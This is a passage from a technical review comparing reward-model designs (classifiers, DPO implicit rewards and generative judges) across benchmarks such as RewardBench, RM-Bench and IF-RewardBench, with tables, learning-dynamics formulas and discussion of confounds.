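The third explanation is that some scoring rules lower judges' scores more than classifiers'. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs, Wang and colleagues found that the judge RewardAnything-8B was right 77.1% of the time when the better answer came first, but only 62.6% of the time when it had to be right in both orders. A judge that guessed independently each time would score 25% under the stricter rule. Classifiers score each answer separately, so the stricter rule doesn't lower their accuracy. Similarly,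 a benchmark that counted ties as failures would lower the scores of judges that give ratings but barely change those of classifiers.

### What each explanation predicts

All three explanations can be true of the same result. The earlier prompt, for example, asks for a sea animal without the letter u. To rank "Whale" above "Tuna", a model must compute its score from something that contains information about the letter, and training must have given that information some weight. There must also be no stronger reason in the test to prefer "Tuna", such as better writing. A failure at any of these points produces the same wrong ranking, so we can't tell from the ranking alone which one occurred.

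Experiments that change one thing at a time can distinguish the three explanations. The table gives the predictions of each explanation in its pure form, which is more extreme than what most of the researchers believe.

| Test | Architecture | Data and base model | Benchmark fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data and base model, different scoring rule | A clear gap, which grows when wording changes but meaning does not | Little or no gap | A gap that shrinks or reverses with the way the pairs were made |
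| Same scoring rule, different data or base model | Small changes; the families keep their order | Large changes, mostly in the areas that the new data or base model covers | Gains mostly on tests whose wrong answers resemble those in the training data |
| Same judge, different protocol | Better results when the judge reasons first; little effect from other changes | Little change, because the model is the same | Changes large enough to alter the ranking |
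| Classifier given the criterion as text | Still behind a judge that writes out its checks | Catches up if its training included such criteria | Catches up where the earlier test had withheld a criterion that decides the winner |

Some outcomes would fit more than one explanation. If implicit rewards lose to classifiers on one test set and beat them on another, that looks like benchmark fit, but Razin and colleagues also expect the gap to depend on the test. They predict more specifically that implicit rewards will do worst on familiar subjects in unfamiliar wording. The architectural prediction in the last row comes from the case for reasoning judges. The argument about tokens and hidden representations isn't obviously relevant to it.

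### Confounds in a leaderboard comparison

A public leaderboard runs none of these tests, because neighbouring entries differ in many ways at once. The main table in *RM-R1* is a good example. The best judge by Chen and colleagues averages 81.5 over three benchmarks, and the best classifier, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, averages 78.8. It would be easy to credit the 2.7 points to reasoning, but at least five other things differ:

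- The judge starts from a Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained on 800,000 examples, many of them reasoning. The classifier starts from Llama 3.1.
- The judge has 32 billion parameters and the classifier 70 billion. Elsewhere in the table the sizes run from 7 to 340 billion, and the developers of the proprietary judges don't publish theirs.
- The judge dates from 2025 and the classifier from 2024, so its developers had newer models and methods to draw on.
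- The two learned from different preference data.
- The judge generates a long analysis for every comparison, while the classifier runs once per answer and writes nothing.

The difference in computation can be much larger than this. To rank seven answers on *IF-RewardBench*, a classifier runs seven times, whereas a judge that compares every pair needs at least 21 calls. Taking a majority vote over repeated calls raises the judges' scores further.

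Even scores for a single model can differ between papers. On RM-Bench, one of the three benchmarks in that average, INF-ORM scores 70.9 according to Chen and colleagues and 75.4 according to Liu and colleagues. This 4.5-point difference is larger than the judge's overall lead. The two teams may have averaged the results differently, a problem that Wang and colleagues found in another paper's RM-Bench scores.

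Counting how many models of each family appear near the top doesn't solve the problem, because the entries aren't independent. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on the first RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. The 16 high rankings may therefore reflect a single good recipe. Researchers also don't always agree on which family a model belongs to. *IF-RewardBench* lists LMUnit-Qwen-2.5-72B as a discriminative model, while Liu and colleagues describe the LMUnit models as generative. LMUnit-Qwen-2.5-72B scored 54.4 on Precise IF, level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and well above every classifier in the original RewardBench 2 table, so its label affects which family looks stronger.

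## Implicit rewards against classifiers trained on the same data

Classifiers and implicit rewards are the easiest two families to compare under controlled conditions, because they can share a base model, training data and loss. When Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench in 2024, they called this comparison "unstudied". They also named one difference that remains even when the data match: DPO training penalises the policy for moving far from its reference model, while classifier training has no similar penalty.

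### The first systematic test

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) ran the comparison later that year in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They used three instruction-tuned models (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B) and three collections of preference pairs. HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena record people's choices between chatbot answers, and UltraFeedback records GPT-4's. For every combination of model and collection, they trained a classifier and a DPO model with three random seeds. They tested both on unused pairs from the same collection (in distribution) and on pairs from five other collections (out of distribution).

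In distribution, the classifier and the implicit reward did about equally well, with the classifier winning 52% of the comparisons. Out of distribution, the classifier won more than 90%, and the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst. With Gemma-7B trained on HH-RLHF, the implicit reward trailed the classifier by 2.0 points on the other collections, even though it led by 3.6 points on held-out HH-RLHF pairs.

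Averaged over the other collections, the classifier scored higher than the implicit reward in all nine combinations, by 1.0 to 4.9 points. With Gemma-2B, the implicit reward scored higher in four of the 15 out-of-distribution pairings of training and test collection, though never by much more than a point. The gap was smaller for Gemma-7B than for Gemma-2B, which might mean that it shrinks with scale, but two sizes are too few to tell.

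Moving to another collection changes both the prompts and the answers, so Lin and colleagues also tested each change separately, using Gemma-2B. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the answers, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts and had versions of Llama 3 8B write new responses. The classifier did better than the implicit reward in both tests.

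They then used each reward model to label new answers for further DPO training. After two rounds, the language model trained with the classifier's labels had a length-adjusted win rate of 13.9% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark. The win rate was 11.1% with the implicit reward's labels and 10.1% before the extra rounds. The classifier's small lead in accuracy made a noticeable difference to the trained model.

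The team tuned each type separately, choosing the settings that worked best on unused UltraFeedback pairs. The classifiers ended up training for one pass over the data and the DPO models for two, at a lower learning rate. This is fair in that each type got its best settings there, but those settings may not be the ones that transfer best to other data.

### Chat Hard with matched training

The appendix to the same paper has RewardBench scores for Gemma-2B, including Chat Hard, where guessing gives 50.

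| Training data | Chat: classifier | Chat: implicit | Chat Hard: classifier | Chat Hard: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 89.6 | 95.8 | 35.9 | 37.5 |
| HH-RLHF | 89.3 | 65.6 | 40.4 | 47.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 95.8 | 93.8 | 46.6 | 39.1 |

On Chat Hard, the implicit reward scored higher than the classifier with two of the three training sets and 7.5 points lower with the third. Averaged over all three, the implicit reward scored 41.4 and the classifier 40.9, which is effectively a tie. Changing the training data moved the classifier's score by almost 11 points, more than switching between the classifier and the implicit reward did with any one training set.

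All six Chat Hard scores are below chance, so these small models mostly scored the trap answer higher. In the HH-RLHF row, the implicit reward scored 7 points higher than the classifier on Chat Hard but 24 points lower on ordinary chat. This suggests that it favored polished answers less, as with the small Qwen chat models, more than that it made better use of the prompt. No Chat Hard score in the table is close to Qwen1.5-14B-Chat's 70.2, so the DPO formula alone did not produce that score.

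### What one training step does to other answers

Razin and colleagues ask why the gap exists when the two types are so similar. They examine how a single update on one training pair, with chosen answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, changes the score of another answer ȳ, possibly to a different prompt. To get a readable formula, they freeze the large network, which keeps all hidden representations fixed. Training then changes only the last layer, which is the vector u in a classifier and the matrix that produces next-token probabilities in an implicit reward.

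A classifier's score is the dot product of u and h, so the update moves u in the direction h(y⁺) − h(y⁻). The score of the other answer changes by

Δr(ȳ) = η · g · ⟨h(ȳ), h(y⁺) − h(y⁻)⟩

Here η is the learning rate and g = σ(r(y⁻) − r(y⁺)), which is close to 1 when the model scores the rejected answer well above the chosen one and close to 0 when it does the reverse. The wording of ȳ affects the change in its score only through its representation h(ȳ). If h(ȳ) is more similar to the chosen answer's representation than to the rejected one's, the score of ȳ goes up, even if ȳ shares no words with the chosen answer.

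An implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so its formula compares every token of ȳ with every token of the two training answers:

Δr(ȳ) ≈ η · g · β² · [Σ ρₖₗ⟨hₖ, hₗ⟩ over y⁺ − Σ ρₖₗ⟨hₖ, hₗ⟩ over y⁻]

In each sum, k runs over the tokens of ȳ and l over the tokens of the training answer. The vectors hₖ and hₗ represent the text that comes before those tokens, so their dot product measures how similar the two contexts are. The coefficient ρₖₗ depends on the tokens themselves:

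ρₖₗ = m − p(token k in context l) − p(token l in context k) + s

where m is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 if not, and s is the dot product of the model's next-token probabilities in the two contexts.

The sign of ρ determines whether this part of the update raises or lowers the other answer's score. Suppose, for example, that in both contexts the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "sure" 0.3 and "certainly" 0.2. Then s = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. If the chosen training answer and the other answer both continue with "yes", ρ = 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.38 = 0.38, and the other answer's score rises. If the other answer continues with "certainly" instead, ρ = 0 − 0.2 − 0.5 + 0.38 = −0.32, and its score falls. This is because probabilities in a given context add up to 1, so "yes" gains partly at the expense of its synonyms. For the rejected answer the signs flip, so lowering the probability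 of "no" can raise that of "nope".

### A theorem for one-word answers

Razin and colleagues prove that this can go as badly as possible in a deliberately simple case. They make three assumptions:

- Hidden representations stay fixed during training.
- Every answer in the training set is one token long.
- Each type of model is able to rank every training pair correctly.

They then train both types by gradient descent, with a small enough learning rate, and test them on one-token answers absent from the training set. Both types reach perfect accuracy on the training pairs. On the new answers, the implicit reward's accuracy is exactly 0.5 throughout training, however good the representations are. The classifier eventually ranks correctly every new pair that the max-margin separator ranks correctly. The max-margin separator is the shortest vector that scores each chosen training answer at least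 1 above its rejected partner.

The 0.5 results from how training changes the last-layer matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The two answers in a training pair follow the same prompt, so the sum that normalises their probabilities cancels out of the loss, and training changes only the rows of tokens that occurred as answers. Two new tokens keep their old rows, so their probabilities can change only by the same factor. Their implicit rewards are therefore always equal, and a tie counts as half a success.

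The guarantee that the classifier can rank new words perfectly holds only if its representations put agreement in one region and disagreement in another. An implicit reward is unlikely to fail this completely in practice, because real answers run to hundreds of tokens, most of which occur somewhere in the training data. The theorem establishes that the mechanism exists, but not how large its effect is for ordinary reward models.

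### Paraphrases

The team's most striking experiment is close to the theorem's conditions, though it trains the whole network. The prompts ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The researchers wrote four agreeing answers, which were always the chosen ones, and four disagreeing answers. They then trained classifiers and implicit rewards on 80 prompts, starting from four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Both scored 1 on the original answers, even for new prompts. On paraphrased answers, the classifiers still scored 1, while the implicit rewards scored 0.022 on training prompts and 0.019 on new ones.

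A score of 0.02 is much stranger than the theorem's 0.5 because it means the implicit rewards almost always ranked disagreement above agreement. The learning dynamics allow this reversal, but the wording of the test probably contributed. Two of the four rejected answers in training begin with "My judgement", and both paraphrased agreeing answers begin with "My response would be". A model that had learned to give lower rewards to answers starting with "My" would fail on all of these paraphrases. It would still be relying on a superficial token-level cue, which is what Razin and colleagues set out to demonstrate. But the score might have been nearer to 0.5 with different sentences.

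### Ordinary chat and mathematics

The more realistic experiments use six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For chat, the researchers trained on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs and tested on 200 held-out pairs, on the same pairs after GPT-4.1 had paraphrased the answers or translated them into French or Spanish, and on mathematics and code. In a second round, they trained on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. The table gives mean accuracies, and its last column shows results for a third type of model, a generative judge trained to answer Yes or No.

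| Training data | Test | Classifier | Implicit reward | Yes/No judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Unused pairs | 0.752 | 0.646 | 0.714 |
| | Same pairs, reworded or translated | 0.665 | 0.602 | 0.666 |
| | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 | 0.616 |
| RewardMATH | Unused pairs | 0.971 | 0.972 | 0.979 |
| | Mathematics from RewardBench | 0.988 | 0.515 | 0.918 |
| | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 | 0.563 |

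In chat, the classifiers' lead over the implicit rewards was about the same on paraphrases (10.8 points) as on the original pairs (10.6), and smaller on Spanish (5.0) and French (2.9) translations. If token-level cues fully explained the gap, it should have widened, because paraphrases and translations change the wording but keep the meaning. Razin and colleagues reply that the unused pairs already amount to a change of wording, since they resemble the training pairs in content but use different words. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a lead for the classifier on familiar data then also counts as support.

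The mathematics results are better evidence. The two types scored equally well on held-out RewardMATH pairs, but on RewardBench's mathematics problems the implicit rewards scored 47 points lower, barely better than guessing. Because these problems come from a different benchmark, more than the wording may have changed, though Razin and colleagues treat this as another change of wording within the same subject.

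Their chat results on familiar data also differ from those of Lin and colleagues. The classifier won every comparison on unused UltraFeedback pairs, whereas in the earlier study it led by 2.7 points with Gemma-2B, 2.6 with Gemma-7B and zero with Mistral-7B. The earlier study also trained on more data, roughly 100,000 examples compared with 2,000 pairs. A larger training set leaves fewer words and phrases unseen, which should help the implicit reward most if the token account is right. Neither team varied the size of the training set to check.

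### New subjects

When trained on chat and tested on mathematics and code, the implicit rewards did better than the classifiers on average, but their lead varied by test. They scored 0.737 against 0.513 on RewardBench's mathematics and 0.830 against 0.754 on its code, while the two types tied on RewardMATH. The lead also varied after training on mathematics. The implicit rewards scored 0.740 against 0.604 on code, but both types scored slightly below chance on chat.

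In Lin and colleagues' RewardBench results, whether implicit rewards beat classifiers on unfamiliar subjects depended on the training data. On Reasoning, the section made up of mathematics and code, their Gemma-2B classifier trained on UltraFeedback scored 83.0 and the implicit reward scored 71.7. With Chatbot Arena as training data, the classifier scored 62.0 and the implicit reward 73.6. Razin and colleagues don't explain their own result and leave open whether implicit rewards consistently win in some cases.

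### The Yes/No judge sides with the classifier

Razin and colleagues trained the Yes/No judge to raise the probability of "Yes" after chosen answers and of "No" after rejected ones. They used the probability of "Yes" as the reward.

The generative judge's learning dynamics resemble the classifier's. Only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" count, so the words of the answer affect the update mainly through a hidden representation of the whole input. Consistent with this, the judge got a perfect score on the paraphrased agreement test, matched the classifier on reworded chat and scored 0.918 on RewardBench's mathematics after training on RewardMATH. It also shared the classifier's weakness on mathematics and code after training on chat.

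The problem comes from scoring an answer by the probability of its own words, not from using token probabilities to produce a score.

### Must an implicit reward learn to write the right answer?

Several researchers had suggested a different reason for the gap. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, and a classifier only has to check. An implicit reward comes from a language model that also generates text, and DPO trains that model to make good answers more probable. If the model had to learn to produce correct answers before it could recognise them, it would be at a disadvantage wherever producing them is harder than checking them.

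Razin and colleagues prove that a model whose implicit reward ranks answers perfectly can still rarely generate a correct one. They multiply the reference model's probability of every correct answer by exp(δ/β), then rescale so that all probabilities add up to 1. The resulting implicit reward scores every correct answer exactly δ above every incorrect one, but the total probability of a correct answer rises by at most a factor of exp(δ/β). When δ equals β, that factor is about 2.7, so if the reference model generates a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the new model does so less than three times in a billion. The "Whale" and "Tuna" example at the start of this reference works the same way on a small scale.

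They then tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is quick, but no fast general method for finding one is known. The team generated networks of ten points and trained an implicit reward and a classifier from Pythia-1B, a small language model, on 1,000 pairs of a valid and an invalid route. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward chose the valid route with an accuracy of 0.993, and the classifier with 0.980. The implicit reward's language model produced no correct routes when it had one attempt at writing a route for each training and test network.

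This refutes the claim that an implicit reward needs to generate in order to check. In this small, artificial case, the implicit reward was also slightly better than the classifier at checking an exact condition. The valid and invalid routes consist of the same ten numbers in different orders, so knowing which tokens are good or bad doesn't help. An implicit reward can evidently learn more than a list of favoured words when the training data require it.

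The team tested two further explanations, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An implicit reward uses the representations at every position in the answer, while a standard classifier uses only the last one, so they trained a classifier on the average over all positions. An implicit reward also subtracts the reference model's log-probability, so they trained an implicit reward without a reference model. The pattern of results stayed the same in both cases. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026), a paper about rewarding individual turns in a conversation, instead attributes the problem with implicit rewards to the noise that comes from dividing one overall verdict among many tokens. This explanation is compatible with the team's, and no experiment so far distinguishes between them.

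### RM-Bench, where the implicit rewards won

The best same-data evidence for implicit rewards comes from *RM-Bench*, by Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024; not the Liu behind the Skywork models). *RM-Bench* covers chat, mathematics, code and safety, and tests whether a reward model detects errors regardless of style. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answer. In chat, the two can differ by one word, such as "entanglement" in place of "superposition" in an explanation of Schrödinger's cat. Each answer has three versions: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Every right version is compared with every wrong one, which gives nine comparisons per prompt.

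The team compared classifiers and DPO models trained on the same data. Both came from Tulu 2.5, a series of open models that the Allen Institute for AI had trained on different preference datasets. StackExchange and Nectar are two further collections of preference pairs.

| Training data | Classifier | Implicit reward | Implicit reward, reference left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1 | 62.1 | 54.4 |
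| StackExchange | 56.9 | 59.9 | 53.6 |
| Nectar | 54.1 | 58.8 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 52.2 | 57.5 | 47.8 |

The implicit reward beat the classifier on all four datasets, by 2.0 to 5.3 points, when it was computed with the reference model, and lost on all four when it was computed without it. The researchers therefore suggest that the advantage comes from the reference model, but these results are weak evidence for that. The implicit reward was trained with the reference included, so we would expect it to do worse when the reference is removed only at test time, whether or not the reference gives implicit rewards an edge over classifiers. Razin and colleagues ran a fairer test by leaving the reference out during training as well, and found that this made little difference to the pattern.

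Style may explain part of the result. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best classifier on RM-Bench, scored 74.7 when both answers had the same style, 89.0 when the right answer had the more attractive style, and 46.6 when the wrong one did. The style bias raised its score by about 14 points when it favored the right answer and lowered it by 28 when it favored the wrong one, so a reward model less influenced by style would have a higher average even if it were no better at detecting errors. A weaker preference for long, formatted answers would be enough to put the DPO models a few points ahead.

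At least one implicit reward clearly has an unusual style bias. SOLAR-10.7B scored 69.4 when the wrong answer had the more attractive style and 57.5 when the right one did. It is the only model in RM-Bench's top 20 with that pattern. SOLAR also did very well on the Neighbor pairs in Chat Hard, where the wrong answer tends to be the more attractive one. A preference for plain answers would help in both cases. This isn't a general property of implicit rewards, though. Tulu-2-DPO-13B has a strong form of the usual bias toward attractive answers, scoring 37.7 when the wrong answer looked better and 86.9 when the right one did.

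Later comparisons have mostly favored classifiers. *AgentRM* (2025) compared classifiers, implicit rewards and prompted judges at choosing among AI agents' actions, and the classifiers worked best.

### How much of this carries over to instructions

Most of these experiments test whether a reward model matches general preferences or identifies a correct solution. None uses Precise IF or the IFEval pairs, so there is no matched comparison of implicit rewards and classifiers on constraints that a program can check.

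The closest benchmark is *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), which tests preferences stated in the prompt. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. Another language model then wrote four versions of the prompt, each suited to only one of the answers. For example, when the task is to define armed robbery, a request for a precise legal definition calls for the short, formal answer, while a request for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop calls for the long, casual one.

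This design avoids the problem that makes Chat Hard difficult to interpret. Each answer is right for one prompt and wrong for the other three, so a reward model whose preferences don't depend on the prompt, such as a preference for or against polish, gets exactly half the pairs right.

Zhou and Li compared a classifier and an implicit reward from the Tulu 3 series, both built on the same 8B model. The classifier got 62.7% of pairs right and the implicit reward 55.4%. When picking the best of four answers, where guessing would get 25%, they scored 39.3% and 31.1% respectively. The classifier was ahead in chat, writing, reasoning and safety, and Zhou and Li report that its rankings were also more stable when they rephrased the prompt. The only other implicit reward they tested, Zephyr-7B-Beta, did slightly worse than the Tulu one.

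This pair of models is limited evidence because the paper establishes only that they share a backbone, not that they learned from the same preference data. The criteria also concern the manner of a whole answer, which a hidden representation probably captures well. A banned letter or a required number of paragraphs is a different kind of criterion, and the Hamiltonian-cycle result is a reason not to assume that implicit rewards must be worse at those.

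Still, RMGAP is the strongest evidence that implicit rewards respond less to the prompt's requirements, and it is consistent with their weak results on the Natural pairs in Chat Hard. Their high scores on the Neighbor pairs more likely come from the preferences of particular models, such as SOLAR.

The scoring rule can explain only a small part of the differences in the public rankings. With matched training data, changing the rule moved Chat Hard scores by at most 7.5 points, raising some and lowering others. The best and worst implicit rewards on the leaderboard use the same formula, yet their Chat Hard scores are almost 37 points apart.

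## Whether generative judges win by reasoning or by being stronger models

Unlike classifiers, the best prompted judges write out an analysis before giving a verdict, and they also run on stronger language models. If the analysis explains their lead, training a small model to reason about answers should reproduce most of it, but if the stronger model explains it, a small reasoning judge may do no better than a classifier. *IF-RewardBench*, by researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, has the most detailed evidence for instruction following because it compares strong prompted models, dedicated judges and classifiers on the same test.

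### How IF-RewardBench works

The benchmark has 842 instructions, with an average of 5.4 constraints each. Of the instructions, 393 are single requests, 202 come at the end of a longer conversation whose earlier constraints still apply, and 247 include a system prompt, which contains standing rules that take priority over the user's wishes. As a precaution also used in Precise IF, a single model from a pool of 16 wrote all eight answers to each instruction. The benchmark includes only the 6,011 answers that appear in at least one valid comparison.

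Some instructions came with a script that checked their constraints. For the rest, two annotators independently marked whether each answer met each constraint, and another person re-examined every disagreement and about a third of the other answers.

The team counts one answer as better than another only if it does at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one. For example, one instruction asks for a meaningful sentence of at least eight words, using no more than ten different letters, followed by a list of those letters. "I see three green trees in the street", with its letters listed, meets every constraint. "She sees bees at the tree" is too short and has no list. "The small cat sleeps on the warm mat" has a list but uses 13 different letters. The first answer is better than both of the others, but the benchmark doesn't compare those two with each other, because each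 meets a constraint that the other breaks.

Annotators then removed ambiguous pairs, such as two answers that both exceed a word limit by different amounts. This left 9,145 comparisons, about 71% of the pairs.

In the overall task, the judges have to find the constraints themselves. In the checklist task, they receive a list of the constraints, and an answer's score is the share they mark as met. Dedicated reward models were tested only on the overall task. The table gives Kendall's τ_b.

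| Judge | Family | Overall | With checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | – | – | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Prompted judge | – | 0.609 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Prompted judge | 0.513 | 0.572 |
| GPT-5 mini | Prompted judge | 0.456 | 0.519 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Prompted judge | 0.288 | 0.395 |
| GLM-4.6 | Prompted judge | 0.270 | 0.422 |
| QwQ-32B | Prompted judge | 0.178 | 0.356 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar classifier | 0.133 | – |
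| Qwen3-32B | Prompted judge | 0.129 | 0.285 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Scalar classifier | 0.124 | – |
| LMUnit-Qwen-2.5-72B | Disputed | 0.081 | – |
| RRM-32B | Dedicated judge | 0.072 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Prompted judge | 0.054 | 0.238 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-32B | Dedicated judge | 0.052 | – |
| Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct | Prompted judge | 0.048 | 0.181 |
| M-Prometheus-14B | Dedicated judge | 0.020 | – |
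| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Prompted judge | 0.000 | 0.089 |

### Strong prompted models lead, dedicated judges trail

Generative judges are at both the top and the bottom of this table. Gemini 3 Flash ordered roughly three quarters of the pairs correctly, while the dedicated judges did barely better than chance. RRM-32B, from *Reward Reasoning Model*, and RM-R1, by Chen and colleagues, both reason before giving a verdict, yet they rank below Skywork's classifier, which is a quarter of their size, and below QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model of the same size that was prompted to judge but not trained for it. Reasoning before the verdict is therefore not sufficient for this task.

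The test conditions favored the general models, which compared every pair of answers and were prompted to put instruction following first. Classifiers get no such instruction, so some of Gemini's lead over Skywork may come from the prompt. But Qwen-2.5-72B had the same prompt and number of comparisons and still scored 0.048, so these advantages do little for a weaker model.

The classifiers' deficit also depends on the kind of instruction. In longer conversations, the Skywork classifier scored 0.205 and the 70B Llama classifier 0.208, ahead of QwQ-32B (0.146) and Qwen3-32B (0.163). But on single requests, QwQ-32B scored 0.280 and Skywork 0.153.

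### Nearly matched pairs

Some classifiers and prompted judges share a base model or nearly do, which removes much of the difference in strength. Malik and colleagues' classifier, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2, scored 0.124, while the slightly newer Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.054 as a prompted judge. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.000 as a prompted judge, while Skywork's classifier on the same base model scored 0.133.

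The third pair is Qwen-2.5-72B as a prompted judge (0.048) and LMUnit on the same base (0.081), but LMUnit isn't an ordinary classifier. Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues (2024), in *LMUnit*, describe a model that receives a prompt, an answer and a "unit test", which is a criterion in plain language. It assigns a probability to each score from 0 to 6 and returns their weighted average:

score = Σ k · P(k), for k = 0 to 6

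LMUnit can write a rationale before scoring but doesn't have to. It is trained to imitate written rationales and scores, with a penalty for missing the target rating and a Bradley-Terry-style loss on the averaged scores. It resembles the Yes/No judge but has a finer scale, so the comparison between them is mainly between a trained model and an untrained one.

The same is true of the other two pairs of models. In each, one model learned from preference data and the other only received a prompt. The trained model won every time, but by small margins. τ_b values of 0.054 and 0.124 correspond to about 53% and 56% of pairs in the right order. So at equal strength, the prompted judges have no advantage in the overall task, even though they can write out their reasoning. This makes it hard to attribute the Gemini and GPT scores to the generative format alone.

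### What a checklist adds

With a checklist, Llama-3.3-70B rose from 0.054 to 0.238, above every dedicated reward model in the overall task. The checklist also roughly doubled the scores of QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B. Gemini 3 Flash gained only 0.059 and GPT-5 mini 0.063. The benchmark's team attributes the lower overall scores to the difficulty of finding the constraints in a complex instruction. The leading models apparently need less help finding them.

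However, the two tasks also differ in format, since a judge examines single answers with a checklist but compares pairs without one. The measured gain from the checklist therefore includes any effect of the format change. The team didn't give the classifiers the constraints in any form, so the results don't show how much a checklist would help them.

Even with the list, the judges miss many violations. The F1 score for detecting violations combines the share of violations a judge finds with the share of its reported violations that are real. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.681, Qwen-2.5-72B 0.251 and human annotators 0.744. Qwen's F1 score for identifying constraints that were met was much higher, at 0.840. The answers meet about three quarters of all constraints, so a judge that approves nearly everything can look accurate while missing most violations.

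The judges were generally better at checking numerical and format constraints than at checking style or whether an answer fits a given role or situation. The gap between models and people was also largest for style and situation, where careful counting doesn't help much.

A judge can also write its own criteria, but that seems less useful. In the DeepSeek paper *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write principles for each prompt before rating the answers. Its accuracy on the IFEval pairs was 55.6% with these principles, compared with 56.0% without them. Accuracy reached 57.5% when the team kept only principles that had led GPT-4o to correct ratings, but that selection required knowing the correct ratings in advance.

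### What thinking adds

The most direct way to test the effect of reasoning is to compare the same model with its thinking mode on and off. In thinking mode, the model writes a long analysis before replying. *IF-RewardBench* makes this comparison for two models.

| Model | Task | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | With checklist | 0.422 | 0.284 |
| GLM-4.6 | Overall | 0.270 | 0.253 |
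| Qwen3-32B | With checklist | 0.285 | 0.253 |
| Qwen3-32B | Overall | 0.129 | 0.106 |

Thinking helped in all four cases, but only GLM-4.6 with a checklist gained much. On the overall task, the choice of model mattered far more than whether it used its thinking mode. GLM-4.6 without thinking scored about twice as high as Qwen3-32B with thinking, and almost twice as high as the Skywork classifier.

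GLM's pattern may arise because a checklist splits the job into separate checks, which benefit from step-by-step reasoning, whereas without a list the judge may overlook a constraint before it starts checking. Qwen3-32B doesn't support this explanation very well, since its score fell slightly more in the checklist task in absolute terms but less in proportion. A judge with thinking mode switched off may still write a short explanation with its verdict, so the experiment measures the value of long reasoning rather than of writing any explanation.

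Repeating the judgment and taking a majority vote also helped. Seven votes raised GLM-4.6's score from 0.422 to 0.484 with the checklist and from 0.270 to 0.304 without it, and nine votes brought no further gain. Even with seven votes, GLM-4.6 scored far below a single run of Gemini 3 Flash in both tasks.

Reasoning can't make up for a judge's wrong idea of what to reward. In 50 of the benchmark's instructions, the system prompt often conflicts with the user's request. In one case, the system prompt demands exactly one sentence in double quotation marks and the user asks for at least two sentences in single ones. GLM-4.6 correctly noted which answer followed which instruction, then chose the one that followed the user's because it assumed the latest instruction had priority. It scored −0.568 on these 50 instructions, which means it ranked most of the pairs in the wrong order. The Skywork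 classifier scored −0.489, Gemini 3 Flash 0.161 and GPT-5 mini 0.211. Without these instructions, GLM-4.6's overall average would rise to roughly 0.33 and Skywork's to roughly 0.18, so GLM-4.6 would still lead Skywork.

*Omni-Reward* (2025), which tests judges on text, images, video and audio, found that writing a critique before judging helped weaker models but did little for strong ones and sometimes hurt them slightly. The checklist result was the opposite, with GLM-4.6 gaining more from thinking than the weaker Qwen3-32B.

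Training seems to reduce the need for written reasoning. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues had their 70B LMUnit model write rationales before scoring, its accuracy on the first RewardBench fell from 91.6% to 83.8%. Further training on good and bad rationales recovered only 1.6 points. Including rationales in the training data helped slightly, as long as the model didn't write any when scoring.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar result for judges with 4 billion parameters that supply rewards for training another model. It compares the judges by the trained model's Elo rating, which is calculated from head-to-head comparisons. Before any judge training, the judge that reasoned first produced the higher peak rating. After judge training, the answer-only judge produced the higher rating, 961 against 803. Reasoning may therefore help most when a model hasn't been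 trained to judge.

### Older benchmarks and best-of-eight selection

The gap between the Skywork classifier and strong general models is much smaller on older tests. The classifier scored 88.1% on the adversarial LLMBar pairs, the same as DeepSeek-V3.2 and within a point of Gemini 3 Flash. On IFBench's 444 pairs, which GPT-4o helped to label, it scored 62.8% and GLM-4.6 scored 61.7%. It also beat GLM-4.6 on Precise IF. GLM-4.6 scored twice as high as the classifier only on *IF-RewardBench*. The older tests use one-off requests and mostly simpler constraints, so the classifier may have a weakness that only shows up on the newer test. The prompt and the pairwise tournament can't fully explain the difference, because the general models used the same pairwise procedure on the older tests.

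To find out which benchmark best predicts practical usefulness, the team collected 300 new instructions from a chat platform. A language model wrote eight answers to each, and each of 15 judges picked the best one. Annotators then measured what share of the constraints the chosen answers met. The judges' scores on *IF-RewardBench* predicted their success at this task much better than their scores on the older benchmarks did.

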